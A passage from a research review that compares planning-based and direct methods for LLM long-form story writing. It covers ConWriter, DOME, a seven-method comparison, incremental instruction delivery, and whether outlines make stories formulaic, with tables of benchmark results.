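ConWriter adds a check to each writing step. Before each scene, the model lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must not change. After writing the scene, it checks the text against these lists and against its record of the story, then rewrites only the sentences that cause a conflict. A scene that still fails the check doesn't enter the record.

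Li and colleagues compared this approach with direct generation and DOME, using the same 20 prompts and three 2026 backbones as in their length tests. The table gives error densities averaged over the backbones.

| Minimum length | Direct generation | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

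DOME beat direct generation in five of the nine combinations of backbone and length, about what chance would give. ConWriter beat direct generation in eight and tied in the ninth, where neither had any detected contradictions. Li and colleagues conclude that planning and memory help only when they are reliably controlled, and that a loose procedure can add noise to a strong model's work.

The size of ConWriter's advantage is less certain. At 12,000 words, the checker found roughly 26 contradictions in 60 direct stories and 14 in 60 ConWriter stories. ConWriter's stories were about a quarter longer, and if the checker misses more contradictions in longer texts, this would further lower the number it finds per word. ConWriter's internal checks also look for the same broad kinds of error that the benchmark counts, so it may be better at passing this test than at avoiding the mistakes readers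 notice.

ConWriter's relative advantage shrank from 86% at 3,000 words to 51% at 12,000. The usual argument for planning implies that the advantage should grow with length, since keeping a record and running checks should help more in a longer story.

### Seven methods on one model

Song's comparison from August 2026 covers more methods but provides much weaker evidence. Song had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write with four methods that use a plan and three that have no outline: direct generation, prompting for step-by-step thinking, and revising a first draft. The scores below are averages over nine texts per method, on two ten-point scales. HANNA's criteria include empathy, surprise and complexity, and WriteJudge's include clarity, relevance and tone.

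| Method | Outline | HANNA | WriteJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperWriter | Yes | 6.50 | 6.61 |
| Direct generation | No | 6.07 | 6.70 |
| Step-by-step thinking | No | 5.93 | 6.17 |
| StoryWriter | Yes | 5.74 | 6.19 |
| CogWriter | Yes | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| DOME | Yes | 5.57 | 6.08 |
| Draft and revise | No | 5.50 | 6.06 |

Direct generation came first on one scale and second on the other. But each score averages only nine texts, three at each of three lengths, and scores for the same method typically varied by one to two points. The model also judged its own writing and worked from existing texts instead of requests.

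The reimplementations were incomplete. StoryWriter lacked its writing stage, SuperWriter lacked its revision stage, and CogWriter lacked the constraints it normally plans around. Some planned methods also produced much longer texts than direct generation. For whole books, StoryWriter averaged about 28,000 characters, compared with about 11,000 for direct generation.

Song also scored the outlines separately and found only a moderate correlation between outline quality and text quality, with rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.58 on the main criteria. This fits LongCat-DeepResearch's result, in which a more complete plan led to a slightly worse report. However, the outline scores are too unstable to show how strong the relationship is, since CogWriter's outlines rank second in the main results and last in the appendix.

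### Knowing the whole task before starting

One reason to plan is that a model can consider everything a text must contain before it commits to a structure. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) compared giving a model the whole request at once with giving it one new requirement at a time over five to nine turns, with a response after each. Six fairly small open models wrote short stories from 160 detailed requests.

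In one task, an android on a spaceship believes she is the last human alive. In the incremental version, the fact that she isn't human first appears in the fifth message, after the model has written about her four times. The model then has to fit the revelation into a story that wasn't designed for it.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did nearly all the scoring and were not told which condition a story came from. Adherence is the share of requirements met, and the other scores are out of 5.

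| Measure | Whole request at once | One requirement at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 85% | 74% |
| Structure and coherence | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Craft | 3.04 | 2.80 |
| Suitability for the genre | 3.13 | 2.90 |
| Characterisation | 2.63 | 2.58 |
| Originality | 2.45 | 2.53 |

The structure score fell more than any other writing score. Three human raters compared 50 of the pairs and found a loss of 0.53 points, close to the models' 0.48. Forgotten requirements don't explain all of the loss, because in 180 pairs where both stories met the same share of requirements, the story written from the whole request still scored 0.24 points higher on structure.

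To combine the two measures, Singh and colleagues multiply adherence $A$ by the structure score $S$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$CI = A \cdot \frac{S - 1}{4}$$

A story that includes every requirement but in an order that makes no sense therefore scores zero. When the requirements came one at a time, the models kept 71% of this score on average, though this varied widely, from 45% for the worst model to 88% for the best.

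This supports settling the structure early, and it gives users a reason to put everything they want into the first message. It doesn't favour an outline over direct generation, because a model given the whole request in a single call can also take all of it into account before it starts. The long conversation may also have caused part of the loss, since the model's context still included all the earlier drafts when it wrote the last one.

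### Whether plans make writing formulaic

Many novelists distrust outlines. *TombWriter* (2026), which presents a tool for writing stories with AI, distinguishes "plotters", who outline the whole story first, from "pantsers", who put characters into a conflict and discover what they do. Stephen King, a pantser, considers strict plots incompatible with spontaneous creativity. Gu and colleagues object that a rigid outline leaves little room for revision and lets early mistakes spread through everything that follows.

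Another worry with language models is that they may fill an outline with the most typical events. Every chapter then has to follow that outline, even if a surprising idea comes up during the writing.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories resembled each other more than the human ones did, according to both human and automatic judgements. The strongest models in particular converged on a generic narrative. Neither telling a model what to avoid nor sampling its words more randomly helped much.

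But outlines may contribute little to this problem. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) investigates post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, as a possible cause. It cites earlier work in which AI stories over-explained their themes and had tidy, single-threaded plots. A model with these tendencies would show them in a story written directly as well as in an outline.

*Agents' Room* comes closest to a direct test in the last column of its results, which measures overlap between stories. Adding a plan left overlap almost unchanged, both with one writing call (33.4% and 33.5%) and with five (44.1% and 43.3%). With other ways of planning, overlap fell to 24% when the model wrote a plan in one call and the story in the next, but rose to 44% when it did both in the same call. How a model plans may therefore matter more than whether it plans. However, the measure only detects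 shared wording, so it can miss stories that have the same plot.

A plan could also make stories less alike by giving each one a different arc. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) gave GPT-4 particular story arcs to follow, such as a rise followed by a fall, but the model succeeded less than 55% of the time. Planning the turning points did reduce plot holes and increase suspense, though.

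The evidence on originality is mixed. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the model judges found stories slightly more original when the requirements came one at a time, the condition closer to discovering a story while writing it. The human raters tended to find these stories less original, but the difference could have been due to chance.

*Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the same outlines twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a more structured procedure for turning an outline into a story. Three professional writers judged 30 pairs of stories and preferred the structured version in 73% of judgements on overall quality and 84% on characterisation. Both versions started from an outline, so the comparison tests ways of using a plan and doesn't show whether having one helps.

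The objection that outlines make models more formulaic is plausible but unproven, because no one has tested it properly. To do so, researchers would need to generate many stories from each prompt, both with and without an outline, and have readers judge how similar each method's plots are.

### The effect on each aspect of quality

Planned systems help meet length targets, but mainly because they divide the writing and check the length of each piece. The benefit depends on the model. At 10,000 words, using a planned system avoids a second attempt about a quarter of the time with Luna and most of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

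An outline by itself has no reliable effect on consistency at this length. Planned systems are more consistent when they also keep an accurate record or check each scene, and they can be less consistent than direct generation when they show the model too little of the earlier text.

A plan should help organisation most, but none of the tests on current models measures its effect on organisation separately. AgentWrite slightly lowered coherence in 2024, and Singh and colleagues' result favours knowing the whole task, which direct generation also allows. *GEIS* improved its articles mostly through rules about content, such as requiring more sources and checking for missing topics. A standard structure can even do harm, since the *GEIS* rule for adding subsections could help a thin article but spoil one that already had a good outline.

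Planning improves topical coverage in factual reports, where the outline also guides the search for sources. The story experiments don't measure coverage, so they can't show whether an outline improves it when the model already has all the material it needs.

The best planning methods hardly change the quality of the prose. They raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by about 0.3 points out of 10 and Luna's by almost nothing. Two other planning methods, StoryWriter and DOME, lowered both models' scores.

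These conclusions apply mostly to texts of about 10,000 words. Wan and Chen limited each direct call to 32,768 tokens, including reasoning text, which left almost no room for a 20,000-word story. The strongest models of late 2026 can write about four times as much in one call. Ho and colleagues made the one comparison at greater length, but it covered only five stories per method and had mixed results.
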